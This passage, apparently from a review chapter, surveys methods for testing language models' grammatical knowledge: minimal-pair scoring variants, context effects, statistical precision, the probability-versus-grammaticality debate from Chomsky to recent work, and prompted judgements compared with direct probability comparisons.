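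The choice of score matters less for a well-built minimal pair. If both sentences have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean always rank them the same way. If they also consist of the same tokens in a different order, SLOR gives the same ranking too. But many pairs swap one word form for another, and the two forms rarely have the same frequency. For example, "is" is more common than "are". Suppose a model assigns log-probabilities of −1.7 to "is" and −2.0 to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the words' log-frequencies are −4.6 and −5.2. The model fails by 0.3 on the plain sum but passes under SLOR, because the context has raised "are" by 3.2 and "is" by only 2.9.

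The plain sum shows which verb the model is more likely to produce, while SLOR shows which verb the context favours once the general frequency of each is set aside. But SLOR tends to overcorrect, so in a close pair it can favour a form merely because it is rare. A correction can have a large effect on particular constructions, such as the Ukrainian vocative, where accuracy rises with length normalisation. A result that holds under several scores is more reliable than one that depends on a single correction. None of these scores guarantees that one threshold will separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences outside matched pairs.

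### Masked models and words in several pieces

For masked models such as BERT, researchers hide each token in turn and add up the results, a score that Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, call the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL:

PLL(s) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all other tokens of s)

Each prediction uses the words on both sides, so the scores of the words that the two sentences share no longer cancel. For example, the hidden word "keys" is easier to predict in the sentence with "are" than in the one with "is". An agreement error can therefore lower the score at the subject as well as at the verb.

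PLL also takes more computation, since a 12-token sentence needs 12 predictions, each from a separate copy of the sentence. Salazar and colleagues showed that a model can learn to estimate the total in one step. With PLL, BERT and the related RoBERTa beat GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 percentage points overall. The advantage was about 10 points on polarity items and on islands, which are parts of a sentence from which a question word normally can't be moved. The models were also trained on different amounts of text (17 gigabytes for BERT, 40 for GPT-2 and 160 for RoBERTa), so the scoring method is not the only difference between them.

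PLL can give too high a score to words that consist of several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". PLL hides only one of these at a time, and each is easy to predict from the other two, so the word gets a high score even where it is unexpected. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this distorted the scores of whole sentences. On a set of simple sentences in which BERT split about a fifth of the words, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher, the opposite of what one would expect.

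They proposed hiding the target token together with all later tokens of the same word. For "souvenir", the model first predicts "so" with the whole word hidden, then "uven" with "so" visible, then "ir" with both earlier tokens visible. They also tried hiding the whole word at every step, but this penalised words split into several tokens too heavily, because the model has to predict "ir" without seeing how the word begins.

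On the same set of simple sentences, scores from the left-to-right variant agreed much better with GPT-2's. On BLiMP, the variant raised the accuracy of the four models Kauf and Ivanova tested by 0.2 to 1.3 points. RoBERTa's smaller version, for example, rose from 85.4% to 86.7%. Hiding the whole word made all four models less accurate than the left-to-right variant did, by up to 2.4 points. These differences are small because BLiMP's pairs are closely matched, but they are large enough to reorder models with similar scores. Kauf and Ivanova tested only English and caution that their results might not hold for languages that build long words from many parts.

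Left-to-right models do not have this flaw, because they predict each piece of a word only from the text before it. If a word has a log-probability of −9.0 as one token, three pieces with log-probabilities of −8.4, −0.5 and −0.1 give the same total. But the mean per token is −9.0 for the single token and −3.0 for the three pieces. A rare word split into several pieces can therefore raise a sentence's score if the score is divided by the number of tokens.

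Spaces can also affect the score, because many models use different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) matches the spacing to how the words normally appear in text. Otherwise, a test can measure the probability of a token that rarely occurs in that position.

### Text before the pair

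Most minimal-pair tests present each sentence on its own, although models are trained on much longer texts. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of context by putting the same text before both sentences of a pair and calculating each sentence's log-probability given that text. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters on BLiMP and 23 of SyntaxGym's 34 sets, using up to about 1,000 tokens of context.

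Placing acceptable sentences from the same paradigm before a test pair raised accuracy on BLiMP by up to 20 percentage points. Unacceptable sentences from the same paradigm had a much larger effect, and more than 700 tokens of them lowered the largest model's accuracy by over 70 points, to well below chance. After many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the model assigned a higher probability to another sentence with the same error than to its correct counterpart. Unacceptable sentences from other paradigms lowered its accuracy by up to 20 points, and sentences from Wikipedia had no significant effect on any of the models.

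Shared words and similar grammatical relations explained little of this. When Sinha and colleagues compared whole groups of BLiMP paradigms, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with overlap in words and 0.11 with overlap in grammatical relations. They attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. On this account, the drop in accuracy doesn't mean the model has lost its knowledge of agreement. A text with forty violations of a rule is likely to contain another, and a good predictor adjusts to that. Longer contexts also shrank the difference between the two sentences' scores, so a smaller change could reverse which sentence scored higher.

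Ordinary tests should therefore score each sentence separately, with no earlier test sentences in the model's context. The results for Wikipedia text suggest that testing isolated sentences isn't badly misleading about how these models handle unrelated running text.

Context affects human judgements too. Lappin summarises *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), in which people rated sentences on their own or after a piece of text. Preceding text, even when irrelevant, raised the ratings of bad sentences and lowered those of good ones. The proposed explanation is that reading the text leaves less attention for the sentence, which pushes ratings towards the middle of the scale. Relevant text also makes a flawed sentence easier to interpret.

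Lappin also reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who used pictures instead of text. Seeing a picture first hardly moved people's ratings towards the middle, but it did move the ratings given by models that process images. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas a model factors it into everything that follows. Both studies tested ratings of single sentences, so they don't show whether the same contexts would change a choice between the two sentences in a pair.

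### How precise is a pair accuracy?

A pair accuracy is an estimate from a sample of pairs. If a model passes a share a of n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 pairs, this gives an interval of 77.5% to 82.5%. SyntaxGym has only about 20 items per phenomenon, so at the same accuracy the interval would be roughly 62% to 98%. A score on a single SyntaxGym set is therefore only a rough indication, even though the items are hand-written.

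The formula assumes that each pair provides new information. Pairs from one template don't, because they have the same structure and reuse the same words. If a model has learned the wrong preference for one verb, it will probably fail most of the pairs with that verb. Suppose 1,000 pairs use 50 verbs, 20 times each, and the results for pairs with the same verb have a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of pairs is then

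1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208

The interval widens to about 74.6–85.4%. Adding new verbs would narrow it, but generating another 1,000 pairs from the same 50 verbs would barely change it. The interval also applies only to sentences of this type, and another template for the same rule might give a quite different score.

Researchers can account for such groups in the analysis. Sinha and colleagues used a regression that gives each test set its own baseline accuracy, so that easy and hard sets don't distort the estimated effect of context. Popa and colleagues used a bootstrap, recalculating the accuracy for 10,000 random resamples of the pairs and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They resampled within each grammatical phenomenon, so all 50 phenomena kept their weight.

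Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because both tend to pass the easy pairs and fail the hard ones. McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which the models agree. If b is the number of pairs that only the first model passes and c the number that only the second passes, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Values of χ² above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For example, one model might pass 800 of 1,000 pairs and another 820. If only the first model passes 20 of the pairs and only the second passes 40, χ² is 6.7, so the difference is significant. If those numbers are 140 and 160, the accuracies are the same but χ² is only 1.3, so the difference is not significant. McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so it can exaggerate the evidence from pairs built from a single template.

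Even a significant difference between two trained models does not prove that one type of model or training text is better. Training starts from random values and usually presents the text in random order, so a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. Popa and colleagues therefore trained every small model five times. Their bootstrap resamples both the pairs and the training runs, and compares two conditions on the same pairs with matching seeds. In one comparison, they trained models on captions from videos for either younger or older children. The difference in accuracy was 2.1 points for GPT-2, with an interval of 0.9 to 3.2, and 0.2 points for GPT-BERT, with an interval of −1.0 to 1.4, which includes zero.

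Pair accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are. A model passes whether the acceptable sentence is 1.01 times or 150 times as probable as the other, but a slight change in wording could easily reverse the first result. The margin, which is the acceptable sentence's score minus the other's, measures this difference. Two models that both pass 80% of pairs may have very different margins, and a model's margins may shift towards the correct form during training even while its accuracy stays the same. Popa and colleagues calculate a margin for every item, averaged over the five runs. Margins are comparable only if they come from the same kind of score, since SLOR divides by length and the plain sum does not. Katz considers it an open empirical question how far a large margin indicates confidence.

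## Can a sentence's probability show that a model knows grammar?

Every one of these scores relies on a premise that linguists have disputed since 1957, namely that probability can reveal something about grammar. In *Syntactic Structures*, published that year, Noam Chomsky argued that it cannot. He compared two strings:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- \*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

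English speakers recognise the first as a sentence, though a nonsensical one, and the second as a jumble. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to treat both as equally "remote" from English. He also expected that ranking strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones "scattered throughout the list".

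*Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) pointed out that the first argument works only if a model gives zero probability to everything it has not seen. A model based on raw counts does that, but smoothing methods set aside some probability for unseen sequences, and one such method was already in print in 1953.

Pereira tried Chomsky's pair on a very simple model trained on newspaper text. It predicts each word from the word before it, by way of 16 classes that it works out during training:

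P(next word | word) = Σ_c P(next word | c) × P(c | word)

Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the newspapers, "green" can lead to the same class as "new" or "large", and that class can lead to "ideas", so the unseen combination gets a reasonable probability. With this model, Pereira found Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed string. A plain model of three-word sequences also gives Chomsky's sentence a higher probability, by a factor of about 38 according to Sprouse and colleagues, who concede that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings.

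The sentence is now so famous that it must appear many times in large models' training text. Futrell (2026) therefore gives GPT-2's probabilities for a new pair of the same kind. "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" has a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and its reversal about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order is 8 times as probable.

Chomsky's remark about the ranked list has held up much better. In another of Futrell's examples, GPT-2 gives "\*Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is 64 times as probable as the grammatical one, and about two trillion times as probable as the sentence about flavorless thoughts.

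### Messages and errors

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Jennifer Hu, Ethan Wilcox and three colleagues explain how a model can order matched sentences correctly when its probabilities do not sort sentences in general. They start from how text comes about. A writer has a message and expresses it either according to the rules of the language or with an error. The probability of a string s is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

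P(s) = Σ_m Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here P(m) is how often people express the message m. The variable g is 1 if the writer follows the rules and 0 if the writer makes an error, and P(g | m) is how often each case occurs with that message. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the writer then produces the string s.

A grammatical string gets nearly all its probability from one source, which is people who meant m and put it correctly. If errors have a small probability ε, this comes to (1 − ε) × P(m), and so

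log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string s′ can arise only through error. The researchers assume that a writer could make K different errors at any step, so one particular error has a probability of about ε/K. Several messages may have a correct wording that is one error away from s′. If P(M₁) is their combined probability, then

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) × P(M₁)

To compare this with the grammatical string, they define A = P(M₁) / (K × P(m)). This number is small unless some message near s′ is much more common than m. The result is

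log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting one from the other gives

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The message term cancels, so the remainder depends on how rare the error is and which other messages are close to the faulty string.

For example, suppose ε is 1/100, K is 20, and each faulty string has only its partner's message nearby, so A is 1/20. Each faulty string is then 2,000 times less probable than its partner.

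| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical partner |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Rare message | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In both pairs, the grammatical sentence is more probable than the ungrammatical one by the same factor. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is 500 times as probable as the grammatical sentence with the rare message, so no probability cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

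### Eight strings about the moon

The researchers illustrate the account with the eight strings made by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the strings are grammatical, and each of these three conveys a different message.

| Grammatical string | Message | Ungrammatical strings one edit away |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | The only moon emerges | \*The moon emerge, \*The moons emerges |
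| A moon emerges | Some moon emerges | \*A moon emerge, \*A moons emerges |
| The moons emerge | More than one moon emerges | \*The moon emerge, \*The moons emerges, \*A moons emerge |

The three grammatical strings and five ungrammatical ones form 15 pairs, seven of which differ by a single edit. GPT-2 assigns lower surprisal to the grammatical strings on average, but it also tends to do so for strings with the singular "moon".

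The table explains the earlier reversal, in which GPT-2 gave "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The faulty string is one edit away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", so the common message about a single moon counts towards P(M₁) and makes A large for this pair. With the invented error rates above, the faulty string becomes more probable than "The moons emerge" once the message about one moon is roughly 2,000 times as common as the message about several. "The moon emerges" is still far more probable than "\*The moon emerge".

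The count of seven is based only on edits, so it includes the pair "\*The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge", which the requirement of matched meaning would exclude.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs six assumptions. The researchers consider them generally plausible, and they suggest that exceptions could help explain how models behave.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
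|---|---|
| Each message has one correct wording, and each correct string has one message | An ambiguous sentence collects probability from several messages, which widens its lead |
| Most sentences that people write are grammatical | ε is large, so the lead of the grammatical sentence shrinks |
| The error rate varies little with the message | Messages that are hard to put into words have smaller leads than easy ones |
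| The grammatical string does not resemble a slip for something much more common | It gains probability from other people's errors |
| Messages several errors away are not vastly more common | A badly garbled stock phrase can have a high probability |
| The messages near the faulty string are about as common, relative to m, in every pair | A varies between pairs, and some pairs come out reversed |

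The researchers satisfy the first assumption partly by defining a message to include the choice of wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, even though they describe the same event. P(m) reflects how common both the idea and the phrasing are, so it cancels only if both sentences in a pair are attempts at the same phrasing.

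The fourth assumption can fail for ordinary sentences. "They will loose the dog" is grammatical and means that they will release it, but many people who write it probably meant "lose". Much of the string's probability would then come from a spelling mistake, so a high score would be weak evidence that the model knows the grammar of the verb "loose".

### Three predictions

The researchers tested the account's three predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters, and for Chinese they used two models trained on Chinese text.

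According to the account, an ungrammatical sentence about a common event should be more probable than one about a rare event, as is true of their grammatical partners. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should therefore rise and fall together from pair to pair. If probability depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same tiny probability. The researchers found a strong correlation between the paired log-probabilities in both languages. It generally weakened as the sentences in a pair became less similar in meaning. They measured this similarity with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

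This only weakly supports the account. Paired sentences share most of their words, so their scores would be correlated under almost any model.

Second, the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair should correlate with the difference in log-probability. If a rating reflects both the plausibility of the message and the seriousness of the error, subtracting one rating from the other removes plausibility, just as subtracting log-probabilities does. The two differences did correlate for 1,883 English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and for 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook.

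The correlation should again weaken for pairs that are less alike in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear decline. The researchers suggest that the English pairs vary more in similarity in the range where the drop was clearest, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese model measured similarity less well. The Chinese set is also small, so dividing it into ten groups by similarity left about 20 pairs or fewer in each.

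Finally, the account predicts that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. To measure this, the researchers pooled the sentences and calculated the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. One can draw this curve by lowering a cut-off from the highest score to the lowest and plotting the share of grammatical sentences above it against the share of ungrammatical ones above it. The area underneath equals the probability that a grammatical sentence g drawn at random scores higher than an ungrammatical sentence u drawn at random, with ties counting half:

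AUC = P(score(g) > score(u)) + ½ × P(score(g) = score(u))

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. Pair accuracy is similar, but it compares each grammatical sentence only with its own partner. In the invented table of common and rare messages, pair accuracy is 100%, but the AUC is 0.75 because the ungrammatical sentence has the higher probability in one of the four possible comparisons.

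On the English sets, the models reached a pair accuracy of about 80%, but the AUC never exceeded 0.75 under any of five scores. Mean log-probability and SLOR best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The gap between the two measures was wider on the Dutch set BLiMP-NL, where Llama 3.1 8B had a pair accuracy of 84% but an AUC of only 0.62. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculated both Dutch figures from mean log-probability.

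The AUC can even fall below 0.5 if the ungrammatical sentences in a pool tend to express more common messages. This may have happened with RuCoLA, a set of single Russian sentences with acceptability labels, where the four models Wang and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47. Other differences between the acceptable and unacceptable sentences could also explain the result.

Models nearly always write grammatically, even though their probabilities separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones so poorly. This is possible because a model generates text by sampling from all its possible strings, and the grammatical ones together can have nearly all the probability even if most of them are individually less probable than some common mistake.

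### Likely sentences and correct sentences

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) locates the problem in the models themselves. Speakers can distinguish whether a sentence is correct from how likely it is. A language model, he argues, represents only likelihood, so it will generally prefer a likely error to an unlikely but correct alternative.

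Katzir's example begins "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and gives two options for the next word, "are" and "destroys". The subject is the singular "duck", so only "destroys" is grammatical, but GPT-4 chose "are". Katzir accepts that later models may do better on such examples, but he argues that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality would still be "entirely foreign" to them, because their judgements would rest on likelihood.

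Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences from a 2025 essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox. One is "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table". The other begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to say that nobody could get it into the lock.

The first sentence has an agreement error, but people often make it when a plural noun comes before the verb. The second is correct, but it is long and describes something unusual, so people are almost certainly less likely to use it. A model that predicts text well should therefore give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

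Katzir connects this with the distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, how they use that knowledge with limited memory and attention. A person who writes "the key to the cabinets are" will often correct it on rereading, so the slip doesn't reflect a gap in knowledge. In his view, a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its errors show faulty knowledge. He supports this with a chat in which GPT-3.5 failed to understand a sentence with nested clauses and did no better when he told it to think longer. Newer assistants can often correct a first answer by working through a problem at length, but this doesn't affect the probabilities that a minimal-pair test measures.

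Under the message-and-error account, likelihood and grammaticality are indeed different and a string's probability mixes them, but these examples are not matched pairs. "Are" and "destroys" differ in number, but they also begin very different statements about the duck. A fair test would compare "destroys" with "\*destroy", and for the key it would compare "is on the table" with "\*are on the table". The likelihood of the message would then be nearly the same within each pair. The paper adds that studies with loosely matched pairs, such as the work of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, risk underestimating what models know.

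The agreement error also shows a limit of the reply. The derivation uses a single ε for all errors, but some errors are much more common than others. When writers often make an error, even a model that matched the text perfectly would pass the pair by only a small margin. If more writers made the error than avoided it, a model would have to predict the text less accurately to pass.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* notes that Katzir and other critics accept that probability sometimes tracks grammaticality closely enough to be informative. The remaining dispute is over whether the model itself distinguishes the two. In a minimal-pair test, the researcher does much of the separating by choosing two sentences with the same message, while the model assigns one probability to each. A consistent preference for the grammatical sentence shows that something correlated with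 grammaticality affects those probabilities, but not that the model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood. Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, therefore look for such a distinction in models' internal states.

Part of Katzir's case would hold even if they found one. In the lecture slides *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, Katzir (2026) argues that science aims to explain, not to approximate surface frequencies. A model could share all of a speaker's preferences and still be a poor theory of how people come to have them. This objection applies to using models as theories of the human mind and doesn't settle how much grammar a model has learned.

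### Judging one sentence at a time

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object to the use of pairs because people can tell whether a sentence is well formed without comparing it to another. In their view, a sentence either violates a rule or it doesn't, and there are no degrees of grammaticality. They argue that judging people on single sentences but models on pairs is a double standard that makes the models look better than they are. If probability reflected grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall below some surprisal threshold and ungrammatical ones above it.

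Leivada and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For two versions of GPT-3, it classified 60% and 58% of sentences correctly, although other researchers had reported near-perfect results for the same models on minimal pairs. Averaging surprisal over the words, or using only the most surprising word, gave slightly lower figures. They then tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of sentences, one of them BLiMP, and the best thresholds classified 55% to 61% of sentences correctly. Speakers do far better, as the linguists' check of CoLA's labels showed.

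One could answer that pairs are needed to control for word frequency and meaning. Leivada and colleagues think anyone who gives this answer concedes their point, since speakers can judge a sentence without these controls.

A threshold on total probability cannot separate the grammatical sentences of a whole language from ungrammatical strings, however well a model knows the grammar. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁴⁹ strings can be as probable as "\*Snails died the old", which has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁹. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and nearly all of them must be less probable than that string. The same argument applies to any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero.

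This argument depends on sentences of unlimited length, so it does not by itself explain the poor results on test sets of short sentences. On this account, those results come from the wide variation in P(m). Even a model that had learned the rules well would be expected to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, so the lack of a threshold is not good evidence that a model hasn't learned them.

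The two sides also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* argues that a test has to suit its subject, and that a squirrel's intelligence should not be judged by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what a model has learned, but it is less convincing if the aim is to show that models are like people. Speakers can easily judge a single sentence, and such judgements are central to how linguists study them, but a model's probabilities alone do not provide one.

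### A correct preference without the rule

The message-and-error account describes how people produce text. To apply it to a language model, the researchers assume only that the model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over strings. The derivation doesn't require the model to represent messages, recognise errors or follow a rule of agreement. Leivada and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that models succeed on pairs because well-formed sentences are more common in the training text. This cannot fully explain success on sentences a model has never seen, but a model could extend the patterns in its training text to new sentences in many ways, only some of which amount to a rule of grammar.

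Even a simple model can give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Pereira's model looks back only one word and sorts words into only 16 classes, yet it gives Chomsky's grammatical sentence 200,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The patterns it has learned among neighbouring words are enough to rank that pair correctly, but not to handle agreement between a verb and a subject further back.

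Larger models can use much longer patterns, but the same problem of interpretation remains. On a pair without an attractor, a model that tracks the subject and one that matches the verb to the nearest noun may prefer the correct sentence by the same margin, in which case the formula cannot distinguish them.

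## Does asking a model which sentence is correct give the same result?

Linguists usually get judgements from speakers by asking for them, and anyone with a chat assistant can ask a language model in the same way. The model's answer to a question in its prompt, the text it receives, is a prompted judgement. This judgement often disagrees with a comparison of the probabilities that the same model assigns to the same sentences.

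Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" directly after the phrase, or can quote the phrase as the start of a sentence, ask the model which word should come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers. A model that followed the request perfectly would give each word the same probability either way, but its training doesn't ensure that it will.

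Answering this question takes more than knowledge of grammar. The model has to judge the quoted sentence rather than continue it, and reply in the form requested. It also must have learned what "grammatical" means, as opposed to "true" or "likely".

A model may also favour one answer regardless of the sentence. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after a grammatical sentence and 0.7 after its ungrammatical partner. It answers "yes" to both and is right about only one, although the difference in probability shows that it distinguishes them. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) would count this pair as passed, because it requires only that "yes" be more probable for the grammatical sentence. When a prompt contains both sentences, a model may likewise favour whichever comes first.

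### Probabilities against prompts

Hu and Levy made the first systematic comparison of the two methods, using four tasks.

| Task | Question to the model | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Which word comes next? | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | Does "arrow" or "interview" follow "The archer released the"? | 395 pairs |
| Sentence judgement | Is this a good sentence of English? | 735 pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP |
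| Sentence comparison | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs |

The experiments covered three Flan-T5 models, which have 80 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Each task had three prompts: a short question, an instruction that began "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a version that put the question between the sentence and the answer.

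Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction. All models that scored above chance when asked did better when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged one at a time.

Hu and Levy also measured how well the methods agreed on individual pairs. For each pair, they took the difference in log-probability between the two sentences and the corresponding difference between the answers, then correlated these differences across pairs. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to judging sentences, and as the prompt became less like the plain sentence.

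A small experiment in Mandarin Chinese had one result in the opposite direction. When asked to compare the sentences in a pair, GPT-3.5 chose the correct one about 80% of the time, but it gave the correct one a higher probability only 60% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may be poor at scoring an isolated Chinese sentence, and that the Chinese text of the prompt helps it. They conclude that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

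### Why small models suffer more

Children, too, may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it, and developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would hurt less capable models more, just as they hurt younger children more. If small models simply knew less grammar, they might do equally badly on both kinds of test.

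They tested 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, meaning that they had only been pretrained. The material included 650 BLiMP pairs, and the prompt asked which of two sentences was "more grammatically correct". If a is the accuracy by probability and q the accuracy when asked, the gap in log odds is

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(q / (1 − q))

A model that scores 80% by probability and 55% when asked has a log-odds gap of 1.19, while one that scores 90% and 85% has a gap of 0.46.

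The gap generally shrank as models got larger, although the statistical evidence for this was modest for grammar (p = 0.046). The Pythia and OLMo models, however, stayed near chance at every size when asked which sentence was correct. In a separate experiment on word prediction, Hu and Frank followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training. Its direct predictions levelled off early, but its answers to the question kept improving. A model can therefore seem to acquire an ability late because it has only just become able to answer questions about it.

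### A dispute over 80 sentences

In a published exchange, researchers debated which of the two methods to use. For *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada had asked two GPT-3 models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and an early version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 test sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in all.

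The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" most often, at 89.1%. It accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences but rejected only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones.

The answers were also unstable. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers about a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. Eighty people judged the same sentences, ten people per phenomenon. They were much more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, changed their answers less often, and improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the task, and replied that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people, nobody can test the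 claim that models have human-like language.

The instability is weaker evidence than the errors. At default settings, these models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer "no" about twice in ten attempts without any change in the model. Varying answers show that the probability of "yes" is well away from 0 and 1, but not that the model applies a different rule each time. This randomness does not explain the errors, since taking the more frequent answer for each sentence raised the share of "yes" to 85%.

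Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared the two sentences' probabilities. Both GPT-3 models now scored at or near the maximum for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also do badly on those sentences, with an accuracy of 47.1%. The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its partner's, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

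Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which was labelled ungrammatical. They also pointed out that people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models could answer freely. When the models got the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels more often than people did.

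In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this replaced an absolute judgement with a relative one. People had judged single sentences, and no probability threshold separated the good sentences from the bad. More than half of the sentences in the new analysis were not from the original study, and nobody had collected human choices between the new pairs. They also criticised how the prompted answers were coded. For example, one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", was counted as correct because it ended in "C".

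The original result accurately describes how three models answered one question. It doesn't show that they lacked the rules, because a model insensitive to these contrasts would not score near the maximum on matched pairs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that the pair results strongly qualify the negative findings. Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs doesn't establish human-like judgement of single sentences. But GPT-4 did judge single sentences, with the same instructions as people, so their objection to pairs doesn't apply to that result. Their complaint about coding does apply, although their one example doesn't show how many answers are affected. Because some speakers reject the labels, a model that matches the labels more often than people do isn't necessarily a better judge of English.

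### Asking in both orders

A prompt that contains both sentences avoids the bias towards "yes", but the order of the sentences then affects the answer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* measures this effect with 1,444 Ukrainian pairs and 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Dmytro Babarytskyi, Oleksandr Babarytskyi and Vadym Savanevych labelled the sentences A and B and asked in Ukrainian which one followed the standard language. They then swapped the sentences and asked again.

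Order consistency is the share of pairs for which a model chooses the same sentence in both orders. Random answers would give about 0.5, and a model that always names the same letter scores 0. The 19 models averaged 0.242, and ten were below 0.05. No base model reached 0.2, though two had 12 billion parameters. All four models above 0.6 had been instruction-tuned, which means trained further on requests and suitable responses. But instruction tuning alone was not enough, since three of the ten models below 0.05 had also been tuned this way, all of them small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

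The researchers conclude that a prompted accuracy from an inconsistent model measures its preference for a position. Their own scoring method makes this too strong. For each order they calculate a margin, the log-probability of the letter for the correct sentence minus that of the other letter, and a model passes if the average of the two margins is positive. Here is an invented model that strongly favours A but also slightly favours the correct sentence:

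| Label of the correct sentence | Margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | A |
| B | −2.6 | A |
| Average | 0.4 | |

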